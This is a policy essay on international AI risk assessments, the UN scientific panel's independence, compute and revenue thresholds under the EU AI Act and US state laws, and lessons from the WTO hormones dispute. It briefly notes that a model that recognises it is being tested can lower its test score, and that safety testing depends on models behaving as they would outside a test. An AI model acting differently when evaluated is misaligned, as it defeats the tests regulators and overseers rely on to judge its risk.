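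The objection resembles the one Tucker and colleagues made to the panel's account of the OpenAI incident. It is a fair criticism of the definition, but less fair to the whole report. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the panel elsewhere identifies design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. It also points out that private firms make many of the decisions about training data and safeguards. Still, the panel gained little by writing a new definition when it could have used one that dozens of governments had already accepted.

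### Who the experts work for

Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke. There is a case for including them, since such companies hold much of the knowledge about frontier models. But the panel assesses their employers' products, and Oweke notes that some of these companies face accusations of suppressing employees' unfavourable research.

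Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. This addresses direct orders, but an employee may favor the company's view without being told to. A stronger policy would require members to publish their financial interests and not to draft passages that affect their employer. Company scientists could still answer technical questions.

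In the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest, decision-making and the approval of reports. The resolution that created the AI panel did not establish how it would adopt such rules. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, Oweke writes, so they settled for a vague text. When the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, Britain urged the panel's members to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee, citing links to a state-owned bank. The panel's July report describes its meetings but not how members resolved their disagreements.

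The panel's funding and staffing raise similar questions. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, supported its work. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed AI companies the panel assesses.

The UN's digital technology office coordinates the secretariat, although Oweke writes that member states had been unwilling to give that office the job, partly because UN agencies compete for mandates and funds. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel's members on content, which is a useful protection. None of this proves that anyone altered a finding. But without government approval, the panel's authority depends heavily on its independence, and published rules would have very little downside.

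### Two assessments instead of one

In July 2024, before the UN panel existed, the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative brought experts together to discuss who should assess AI risks. Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single body could be quick, rigorous, inclusive and politically accepted at once. They proposed two reports that would make up for each other's weaknesses.

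| Proposal in 2024 | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A broad UN report that governments help to write, over several years | The UN panel covers a broad range of subjects, but it reports yearly and governments have no part in the writing |
| A separate yearly report on advanced AI, led by independent scientists | The International AI Safety Report has continued, with a second edition in February 2026 |
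| A permanent home for that report, perhaps at the OECD, the International Science Council or the network of AI safety institutes | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provided the secretariat for the 2026 edition |
| Coordination that doesn't make either report depend on the other | The two share a chair and several experts, and the Safety Report narrowed its scope |

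There are now two reports, as proposed, but without the proposed difference between them. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led process at the UN could dilute the discussion of AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that government participation brings. The UN chose a process close to the one they warned about. Independent experts now produce both assessments every year, and governments are not asked to approve a summary of either.

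For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues concentrated on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to complement the UN panel, which covers most of these topics along with AI's benefits.

If the UN panel and the Safety Report reach the same conclusion, an official may count two confirmations, even though some of the same people judged the same body of evidence. Besides Bengio, the panel's members include Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, who were both senior advisers to the Safety Report. The panel also cites the Safety Report for several of its claims, including the evidence dilemma. Separate teams could test each other's conclusions by assessing a few disputed questions without seeing each other's drafts.

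Bommasani was first author on the 2024 statement that called for a high standard of evidence. He distinguishes evidence synthesis, which organises what researchers have found, from consensus formation, in which they argue until they agree or work out why they can't. He regards the International AI Safety Report as the best synthesis available, but in 2025 he found no established process for forming a consensus on AI policy. He proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, run pilots based on the IPCC. NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people in 2024 and has the standing among researchers that political summits lack.

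Industry influence is an obvious difficulty. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding and that many of its attendees and leaders come from companies, but he thinks the conference can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in paper reviews. A reviewer with a conflict can pass the paper to someone else, but a large share of the conference has an interest in whether frontier models need stricter rules. NeurIPS also has many people who know how models work, but fewer who know how fraud victims behave or labour markets adjust. It could still be very useful on narrower technical questions, such as whether a hacking benchmark predicts real attacks.

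Bommasani and the Carnegie group also disagree about whether parallel efforts help. Bommasani warns that several consensus processes could split the field, while Pouget and colleagues want more than one assessment. Both can be right, because comparing two syntheses can expose mistakes in each, but two conflicting official "consensus" statements would let every government choose the one it prefers.

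### Keeping an assessment current

Even a yearly report goes out of date quickly, as the 2026 Safety Report's findings on cyberattacks did within months. Both AI assessments therefore publish shorter documents between editions. *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) came out in October 2025 and covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. A second update followed before the 2026 edition. The UN panel can issue thematic briefs whenever it considers them necessary. It published its first brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face, as an "advance unedited version" two months after OpenAI admitted responsibility (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI).

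The briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, as Oweke points out. This is reasonable for the sake of speed if readers can see how much scrutiny each finding has had. Each finding could carry a date and a note on who reviewed it, and the next full edition could confirm, correct or withdraw it. The experts would also save time by revising only the findings that new evidence affects. If they had written down in advance what would change each finding, they would know which ones to revisit when a new model or study appeared.

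The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027. Governments writing rules before then will have to combine the July report with later briefs and newer research that neither assessment covers.

### When the leading developer country stands apart

The United States signed the Bletchley Declaration and nominated an expert to advise on the first Safety Report. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, but none from the United States. Bengio said American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The Department of Commerce, which the 2025 edition had named, did not comment on the decision.

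The US openly opposed the UN panel. In February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with the US, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to The Republic, an American newspaper.

The US representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and cited sovereignty. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition, the United Nations reported. The panel cannot regulate anything, although its reports may influence countries that do. It had published nothing when the US voted, so the US was objecting to the institution and not to any scientific finding.

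The change in Washington had begun earlier. Bommasani contrasts Vice President Kamala Harris, who spoke in 2023 of addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk", with Vice President J.D. Vance, who told the Paris summit in 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity". If a shared understanding depends on every government's endorsement, an election in one country can end it.

Whether the understanding is still shared depends on what "shared" means. The US and China, which develop almost all the leading models, take part in different ways.

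| Form of participation | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Scientists help to produce the assessments** | Yes, including two members of the UN panel | Yes, including two members of the UN panel |
| **Government nominated an adviser to the 2026 Safety Report** | No | Yes |
| **Government's position on the UN panel's appointment** | Voted against | Did not oppose it, and asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue |
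| **Developers reviewed the 2026 Safety Report** | Yes, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft | None listed |
| **State body belongs to the international testing network** | Yes | No |

China's government takes part in the assessments but not in the testing network, and the American government does the reverse. The scientific understanding is shared in that researchers from both countries help write the assessments and anyone can check the published sources, but the two governments have not accepted the same findings as a basis for policy.

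An IPCC-style process might not have solved this. If governments had to approve every line by consensus, the US could have blocked findings it disliked, or stayed away and weakened the result. The UN panel could publish less than five months after the American vote because it doesn't need government approval.

The more serious loss is evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI estimates that 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States. The country also has most of the leading developers and many of the logs, internal tests and unreleased models that would settle disputed questions. American companies can comment on a draft without disclosing any of this evidence, and an international panel can't compel them to disclose it. The US government can more easily obtain it but isn't obliged to share it.

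American officials could still contribute without endorsing either assessment. They could publish test results in a form that other countries can check, or let a partner institute confirm them confidentially. Other governments can use the assessments as long as they don't suggest that Washington has agreed to them.

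## Turning findings into thresholds and duties

A government can accept every finding in a scientific assessment and still not know what to require of anyone. For example, it may accept that AI makes some cyberattacks easier, but to write a rule it must also decide which companies must act, what they must do and when their duties begin. Turning a finding into a rule takes six steps, which the table illustrates with an invented rule on AI-assisted attacks that shut down hospitals' computers.

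| Step | Invented example | What evidence can settle | What officials have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Choose the harm** | Attacks that shut down hospitals' computers | How often they happen and what they do to patients | Whether this harm deserves a rule before others do |
| **2. Decide how much risk is acceptable** | AI may add one shutdown a decade | What it would cost to get the risk lower | Whether one a decade is tolerable |
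| **3. Pick a measurable proxy** | A model's score on a hacking test | How well the score predicts real attacks | How much testing to demand of companies |
| **4. Set the threshold** | 60% of the test's tasks | How many dangerous models each threshold would catch or miss | How much worse a miss is than a false alarm |
| **5. Attach a duty** | An outside security review before release | How much harm the review prevents, and its cost | Who should pay |
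| **6. Set a date or trigger for review** | Every two years, or after an attack that used a model below the threshold | How fast the proxy is losing its accuracy | How much stability companies deserve |

Only the third step rests mainly on evidence. The number set in the fourth step depends on how many false alarms officials would accept to avoid one miss, which is a value judgment even though the step looks just as technical. Values also enter at the start. Fry argues that the idea of risk tends to reproduce dominant views about whose interests matter most, so a harm to people with little influence may never reach the second step.

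### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Regulators can aim to eliminate a risk, reduce it to an acceptable level, reduce it until the cost becomes unbearable, or balance the reduction against its cost. *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) takes these four aims from the legal scholar Cary Coglianese.

The same facts can lead to different rules, depending on the regulator's aim. Suppose a kind of AI fraud costs $10 million a year. One safeguard costs $1 million and prevents $6 million of the loss. A second costs $4 million and prevents another $3 million, and only a ban costing $50 million would prevent the rest. A regulator who balances costs against benefits adopts only the first safeguard. One who accepts a loss of up to $2 million needs both safeguards, and one who wants no fraud at all has to impose the ban.

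Nuclear regulators set numerical limits on risk. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) cite two American examples in *Affirmative safety*. Reactor accidents may add no more than 0.1% to certain other risks of death people already face, and a reactor's design must keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. If someone's yearly chance of dying in other accidents is 1 in 2,000, the first limit lets reactor accidents add at most 1 in 2 million.

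When a limit applies to each reactor, the country's total risk still grows with the number of reactors. A hundred reactors that only just met the second limit would together have one damaged core a century on average. A limit on AI risk would have the same problem, so it would have to specify whether it applies to each model, each developer or all of them together.

### Choosing what to measure

Nobody can measure a new model's risk directly before release, so regulators use proxies. The common ones reflect different parts of the risk. Training compute and test scores indicate the hazard, the number of users indicates exposure, and the area of use mostly indicates how severe a mistake would be. A developer's revenue mainly indicates whether it can afford to comply.

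| Proxy | What links it to risk | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | More computation in training has generally produced more capable models | It misses gains from better methods and from computation at the time of use |
| **Tested capability** | It is the most direct measure of the hazard | Nobody knows it before training, and weak testing or a model that recognises the test can lower the score |
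| **Number of users** | More people are exposed if something goes wrong | A dangerous model may have few users, and nobody can count everyone who runs an open-weight model |
| **Developer revenue** | Rich companies can afford to train the most capable models | It misses a small developer with a dangerous model |
| **Area of use** | A mistake in policing usually does more harm than one in spell-checking | It catches harmless tools in sensitive areas, and a general-purpose model has no single area |

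Training compute became the standard proxy largely for practical reasons. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer can estimate compute before training begins. Outsiders such as cloud providers can potentially check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Compute also rises with cost, so the duties fall on well-funded developers.

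There are two ways to calculate how many operations were used to train a model. One multiplies the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by the fragments of text it learned from, and by about six. Llama 3 405B, the Meta model from the hacking study described earlier, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion fragments, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The other multiplies the number of chips by the speed at which they ran and the length of training. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of that speed, they reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days.

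Training compute now predicts less reliably what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains in mathematics, programming and science when models use more computation to reason step by step before they answer. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and then lets it write a hundred times as much reasoning for each question. The model may now solve problems it used to fail, but its training compute is the same. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, which gives the small model the benefit of computation that may not appear in its own total.

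Erben and colleagues suggest counting all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, with specific exceptions. That would close some gaps, but not the one created by extra reasoning, which changes no parameters. They therefore recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of ability.

A top-20 rule suits a regulator worried about abilities nobody has seen before, since those will probably appear first in the most advanced models. It works less well for a known danger, because a model that can help shut down a hospital is no safer once 20 better models exist. For that risk, a regulator needs a test of the ability itself. A Centre for the Governance of AI paper, also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, supports combining the two approaches. It argues that compute is an imperfect proxy but the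 best initial filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

### How the two errors decide the threshold

Any threshold based on an imperfect proxy for risk will miss some dangerous models and burden some harmless ones. In a hypothetical example, 20 of the 200 models regulators must consider are truly high-risk.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **High-risk models caught** | 16 | 19 |
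| **High-risk models missed** | 4 | 1 |
| **Other models wrongly flagged** | 18 | 54 |
| **Share of flagged models that are high-risk** | 47% | 26% |
| **Total cost if a miss costs $5 million** | **$38 million** | $59 million |
| **Total cost if a miss costs $12 million** | $66 million | $66 million |
| **Total cost if a miss costs $50 million** | $218 million | **$104 million** |

The costs are based on the assumption that each wrongly flagged model wastes $1 million. The lower threshold catches three more dangerous models but adds 36 false alarms, or 12 for each extra dangerous model caught. It is therefore the better choice if a miss costs more than 12 times as much as a false alarm. Flagging all 200 models would catch the last dangerous one but add 126 false alarms, so it makes sense only if a miss costs more than 126 times as much as a false alarm.

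The cost of a miss is the harm that the duty would have prevented, minus the cost of the duty, rather than all the harm that the model does. If a high-risk model causes $100 million of expected harm and the duty prevents 10% of it for $1 million, a miss costs $9 million and the higher threshold is better. If the duty prevents 30% for the same $1 million, a miss costs $29 million and the lower threshold is better. Regulators therefore need some idea of how well the duty works to choose a threshold sensibly.

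Regulators can often do better by splitting the duty in two. Suppose the lower threshold triggers only a test that costs $100,000, and the full duty applies only to models that fail it. The test fails 18 of the 19 high-risk models and clears 45 of the 54 others. If missing a high-risk model costs $12 million, the total cost is about $40 million, compared with $66 million if the full duty applies to every model above the lower threshold. If a miss costs $50 million, the one high-risk model the test clears makes splitting the duty slightly more expensive ($116 million against $104 million).

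Nobody has a list of which models are truly high-risk. Regulators could estimate how many the threshold misses by thoroughly testing a random sample of the models below it, but few rules provide for this.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes it as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

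Under the EU AI Act, a system's area of use is the main proxy for its risk. The Act bans a few practices as an unacceptable risk and sets heavy duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing. Chatbots and generated images fall in a limited-risk category, which requires disclosure that they involve AI. Most other systems carry no duties.

The Act's heaviest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk". Their developers must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A model is in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Article 51* presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them, though a developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also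 designate a model below this threshold, considering criteria such as its size, its training data and its number of registered users.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt such a decision. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission appointed its members on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms. A simple majority of them can issue an alert if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the criteria for systemic risk. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model, require safeguards or designate it as posing systemic risk. The panel is the Act's main way of catching dangerous models that compute thresholds miss, but it works only if the members find out about those models. A third of the members can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but the Commission's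 AI Office may turn them down.

The duties are broad, so the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to meet them. One of its commitments covers who at a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four jobs that a developer must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. But under the Code, each developer sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, so companies make much of the value judgement in the second step.

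Following the Code does not give a company a legal presumption that it complies. Only official technical standards can, and European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

#### After the 2026 amendment

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The main dates are now as follows.

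| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| **2 August 2025** | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| **2 August 2026** | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| **2 December 2026** | A new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| **2 December 2027** | Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas of use, originally due in August 2026 |
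| **2 August 2028** | Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published the first one only in October 2026. The EU had chosen the harms, categories and duties before anyone had worked out how a company would show that it complied.

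The new ban has no numerical threshold. It covers systems intended to make such images, as well as any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. This design is sensible for a harm with such strong evidence, although "sufficiently" leaves regulators and courts to decide how much risk is acceptable.

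The rules for general-purpose models kept their timetable. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Uuk also describes an open letter whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

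#### A definition that moves and a number that doesn't

The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so what counts as high-impact changes as AI improves, but the 10²⁵ figure does not change automatically. The Commission can change it without a new law, and must do so "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the article sets no date for reviewing the figure.

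The Commission has been slow to use this power. In August 2025 it was about to brief governments on plans for an update, according to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. An internal note in early 2026 made reviewing the threshold a priority but set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April the Commission still had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). In July the threshold was still 10²⁵, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

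It is unclear whether the 10²⁵ compute threshold should be raised or lowered. As developers train larger models, more models exceed it, and a regulator with limited staff would want to raise it. But better methods and longer reasoning make models below the threshold more dangerous than they were in 2024, which is a reason to lower it. No single number can address both problems. A low compute threshold that triggers a capability test would come closer, but it would require more testing.

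### Thresholds in US state laws

California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, so Llama 3 405B is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. Under SB 53, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a full safety framework, and New York's RAISE Act applies to developers above the same revenue threshold.

The revenue test protects start-ups from costs they can't afford, but a company's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A company with $50 million in revenue could release a model that helps with hacking as much as a larger rival's does. The test would make more sense for expensive duties than for cheap ones such as incident reporting, where a small developer's report is as useful as a large one's.

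California also cannot add a model below the compute threshold without changing its law, whereas the European Commission can. However, the state's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, so legislators regularly have occasion to revise them. The EU has no fixed schedule and calls for updates only "when necessary".

### Two objections to risk-based AI rules

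Ebers thinks that risk-based regulation is the right approach to AI but that the AI Act fails to follow it. His research received funding from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, though he describes the work as independent.

He complains that lawmakers had little evidence for the categories. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations, some with closed questions and suggested answers, and admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. He concludes that the categories are a political compromise and largely arbitrary.

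He also objects that the Act classifies systems from a list instead of case by case. A tool that finds duplicate records can count as high-risk because of the sector that uses it, unless its provider documents why it should be exempt. A care robot that talks to elderly people may escape the high-risk rules because it is not legally a medical device.

Ebers argues that the AI Act also ignores benefits. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer justify a risk by showing that the benefits outweigh it, so doctors might use a diagnostic system that is very accurate but hard to explain. It is unclear whether the AI Act allows this justification.

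He criticises the 10²⁵ figure, arguing that risk also depends on a model's design, data and use, that smaller models can be as risky as larger ones, and that France and Germany lobbied for a figure that would spare their own start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, likewise sees compute thresholds as a significant departure from technological neutrality, the principle that laws should regulate what a technology does, not how it works.

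Much of this is right, but classifying each case on its merits would require estimates of likelihood that don't exist for most AI risks. A list at least lets a company know in advance how its system will be classified. Ebers's arguments are also in tension. He says that violations of fundamental rights can't be ranked from trivial to serious, but also that the Act should weigh risks against benefits. A regulator can't fully satisfy both demands where rights are at stake.

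Ebers believes that guidelines, standards and delegated acts can fix the Act without a new law. The 2026 amendment made one change of the kind he wanted by narrowing the definition of a safety component, because the old definition could classify systems as high-risk when the danger they posed didn't justify it.

The other objection would apply even to a perfectly risk-based law. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that such laws treat risk as a fixed property of a system, when companies and users change their behaviour in response to the rules. A developer may split a product into parts that each stay below a threshold, or pass the risk on to customers. Compliance then rises while the harm moves to where regulators aren't looking. Paz thinks better risk models would not help, because they would share the same mistaken idea of risk.

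The effect could be large. In the example of 200 models, suppose the developers of four of the 16 high-risk models caught by the higher threshold find a way under it, so that it catches only 12. If nobody evades the lower threshold, it catches seven more than the higher one, with the same 36 extra false alarms. The lower threshold is then the better choice once a miss is about five times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 12 times.

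Paz does not measure how often AI companies behave this way, though, and people adapt to every kind of rule. The paper recommends monitoring, simulating a policy before adopting it, and revising it as its effects appear, all of which a risk-based law can include. The most useful lesson is that, in the review, regulators should look for models that cluster just below a threshold and measure harm outside the regulated group as well as inside it.

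### Whether the duties work

A well-chosen threshold is useful only if the duty it triggers reduces harm. The broadest evidence on duties comes from *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures and four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. Eight of the measures stood out in the experts' responses.

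| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would effectively reduce the risk (lowest and highest of the four risks) |
|---|---|
| **Reporting incidents and sharing security information** | 70–91% |
| **Risk assessment before release** | 70–86% |
| **Outside audit of the model before release** | 62–87% |
| **Outside review of how the company tests** | 63–83% |
| **Protection for whistleblowers** | 66–75% |
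| **Governance focused on risk, such as a chief risk officer** | 59–79% |
| **Limits set by a third party that halt development or release** | 51–78% |
| **Filters on what users enter and what the model produces** | 51–84% |

At least 91% of the experts thought each of the 27 measures was technically feasible. This is useful evidence that regulators have many plausible options, but it doesn't show how much harm any of them would prevent. Experts could agree just as strongly that a measure is feasible whether it prevents 5% of a harm or 50%, and a difference of that size changed the threshold in the earlier calculation.

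The researchers also assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well, and that competent regulators would oversee it. Only about six of the 76 experts came from industry. The list of measures was drawn partly from those that experts had already recommended for similar risks, so high agreement was likely. Several of the researchers, including Uuk, worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules.

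Other support comes from analogy. The European Commission's report on the Code says the Code's rules on responsibility reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. Fry describes a similar arrangement at Australian financial firms, where managers own the risks they create, separate specialists challenge them, and a third group checks every year that the system works. Practices that have been used in banking for decades are reasonable candidates for AI, but nobody has shown how much they reduce AI harm.

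Thresholds themselves could produce better evidence about whether the duties attached to them work. Models just above and just below a compute threshold should be fairly similar, except that only the developers of those above it have the extra duties. If the models above the threshold had clearly fewer near-misses for the same amount of use, the duties would probably be part of the reason. The comparison would require incident reports from both groups, and it would fail if developers deliberately stayed below the threshold. With only tens of models, it might also take years to tell an effect from chance.

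### Making developers prove that risk is low

Under most of these rules, a developer may release a model once it has carried out its duties. Wasil and colleagues would also have regulators set a maximum probability for each kind of disaster and require developers to show that their activities stay below it. Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major biological weapons risk or a widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democracy, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

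A developer could draw on evidence from the model's outputs, internal workings and training, and from company practices such as security and emergency planning. The approach is modeled on nuclear power, where the company has to make the case for safety.

The suggested limits don't specify what period they cover or whether they apply to a single developer or to all developers together. If 20 developers each ran an independent risk of 1 in 100,000, the combined risk would be about 1 in 5,000. A yearly limit also allows far more risk over a decade than the same limit applied to the whole life of a model.

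Proving such a low probability is also beyond current methods. A developer would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to show, by testing alone and with 95% confidence, that a model fails less than once in 100,000 attempts. The trials would have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave as it would outside a test. Evidence from a model's internals could help in principle, but in 2024 Wasil and colleagues knew of no findings from such research that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case. Anthropic has since used these methods to look for test awareness, but this is still far from establishing a probability of failure.

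A strict limit would therefore in effect ban the most capable models until the science improves. Supporters may accept that, since they think a company that can't show its product is safe shouldn't release it. Opponents reply that society would lose the benefits of models that might have been harmless. More evidence would narrow the disagreement, but until it is available, governments have to decide whether developers or the public should bear the consequences of the uncertainty.

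Some developers have already accepted a milder form of this burden. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. A law could make this practice a duty by requiring developers to add specified safeguards before release if they can't rule out a named capability. Regulators could enforce this without agreeing on a probability, though they would still have to decide how much testing is enough to rule out a capability.

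## Using the same evidence under different national laws

The Bletchley signatories planned to share their science, but each would write its own rules. Food regulators have worked this way since the World Trade Organization (WTO) began in 1995. Their longest dispute is a good guide to which disagreements shared science can settle when governments want different levels of protection.

### How food safety does it

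International expert committees assess the risks in food. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), for example, covers additives and veterinary drugs. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, where governments vote, uses the committees' work to set reference standards, such as the recommended maximum drug residue in beef. Each country then writes its own food law.

The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement) sets the limits on those laws. WTO members keep the right to choose their own level of protection, but their obligations to each other depend on how they use the evidence.

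| What a country wants to do | What it owes other members |
|---|---|
| **Follow the Codex standard** | Nothing more, because the others must presume that its rule is lawful |
| **Be stricter than Codex** | A risk assessment that supports the rule |
| **Act before there is enough evidence** | A rule based on the information available, a search for the missing evidence, and a review "within a reasonable period of time" |
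| **Export food made under different rules** | Proof that those rules reach the importer's level of protection, and access for the importer's inspectors |

A country can choose to accept almost no risk without defending that choice, but it has to show that its rule addresses a real risk, restricts trade no more than necessary and isn't a disguised way to protect its own farmers. If the rule hurts another member's exports and doesn't follow an international standard, the country must also explain its reasons on request.

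Food law deals with the evidence dilemma by allowing provisional rules. The agreement doesn't specify what happens if a government adopts one and then neglects the research. Lang (2008) reads WTO rulings as suggesting that the rule becomes unlawful, and argues that this is wrong in principle and contrary to the text. Under Lang's own view, the rule would remain lawful and people would stay protected, but the government would have less reason to do the research.

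### The hormones dispute

Farmers in the United States and Canada used six growth hormones on cattle, three natural and three synthetic. In the 1980s the European Communities, now the EU, banned both European and imported meat from cattle treated with these hormones. The US and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO in 1996.

Both sides drew on much of the same science. Studies had found that hormones of this kind could cause cancer. JECFA had assessed five of the six and concluded that their residues in meat were safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. The two sides disagreed about whether farmers did follow it and about how much extra cancer risk was acceptable, with the Europeans wanting none. Codex members were divided too, and adopted standards for the five hormones in 1995 by only 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions.

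The WTO Appellate Body ruled against the ban in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), but its reading of the agreement leaves cautious governments considerable discretion. The last column of the table applies this reasoning to AI, where no such treaty exists.

| Issue | What the judges decided | What the same approach would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who assesses the risk** | A country may rely on another country's assessment or an international body's | A small country could base a rule on the International AI Safety Report |
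| **How large the risk must be** | There is no minimum | A government could act on a risk that nobody can quantify |
| **Minority opinions** | A government may act in good faith on the view of qualified and respected dissenters | A split among AI experts would not rule out a strict law |
| **Misuse** | Assessors may count it, because the risk that matters is in "the real world where people live and work and die" | Assessors could count what criminals do with a model |
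| **Relevance** | The evidence must address the particular risk and reasonably support the rule | General evidence that AI is dangerous would not justify a specific ban |

The European ban on hormone-treated meat failed because the evidence for it was not relevant enough. Most studies of hormone residues in meat found them safe, and the studies that found a danger were about hormones in general. One scientist estimated the risk at between zero and one in a million but had not studied the residues himself. The Europeans had a better argument, that farmers might misuse the hormones. The judges accepted that a risk assessment could cover misuse, but the Europeans had never assessed how common it was in the exporting countries. A government that restricted AI models because of biological weapons could have the same trouble, because most of its evidence would be about the knowledge models contain.

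The sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate, had no Codex standard. The US and Canada declined to submit any assessment of it because the material was confidential and belonged to companies. The judges found "an almost complete absence of evidence", and Europe lost on this hormone too because it could not cite a risk assessment. An AI treaty with the same rule would reward developers and their home governments for keeping test results secret, unless it also required them to disclose the results.

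The EU kept the ban, and the US and Canada imposed trade sanctions. After commissioning more research, the EU amended the ban in 2003, making it permanent for one hormone and provisional for the other five. The American trade office pointed out that the EU had earlier claimed to have enough evidence against those five (USTR, 2008). The EU then asked the WTO to end the sanctions.

The second case, which ended in 2008, was partly about who could judge the science. A WTO panel had consulted two scientists who had worked on JECFA's evaluations. *United States—Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC-Hormones Dispute* (Cho, 2009) reports that the WTO Appellate Body found this improper because the EU's own assessment disputed those evaluations. Replacements would have been hard to find. According to the Appellate Body, only six available candidates had extensive expertise in risk analysis,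 and at least one side had objected to each of them. A dispute over AI could face the same shortage, because Bengio leads both of the international assessments, and many other leading researchers have advised them or work for developers.

The judges also recognised that a country that chooses more protection may need different research from that behind the international standard. A government that tolerates one extra cancer in a million people needs evidence about lower doses than a government that tolerates one in a thousand. Sharing all existing studies may therefore not give the stricter country the evidence it needs.

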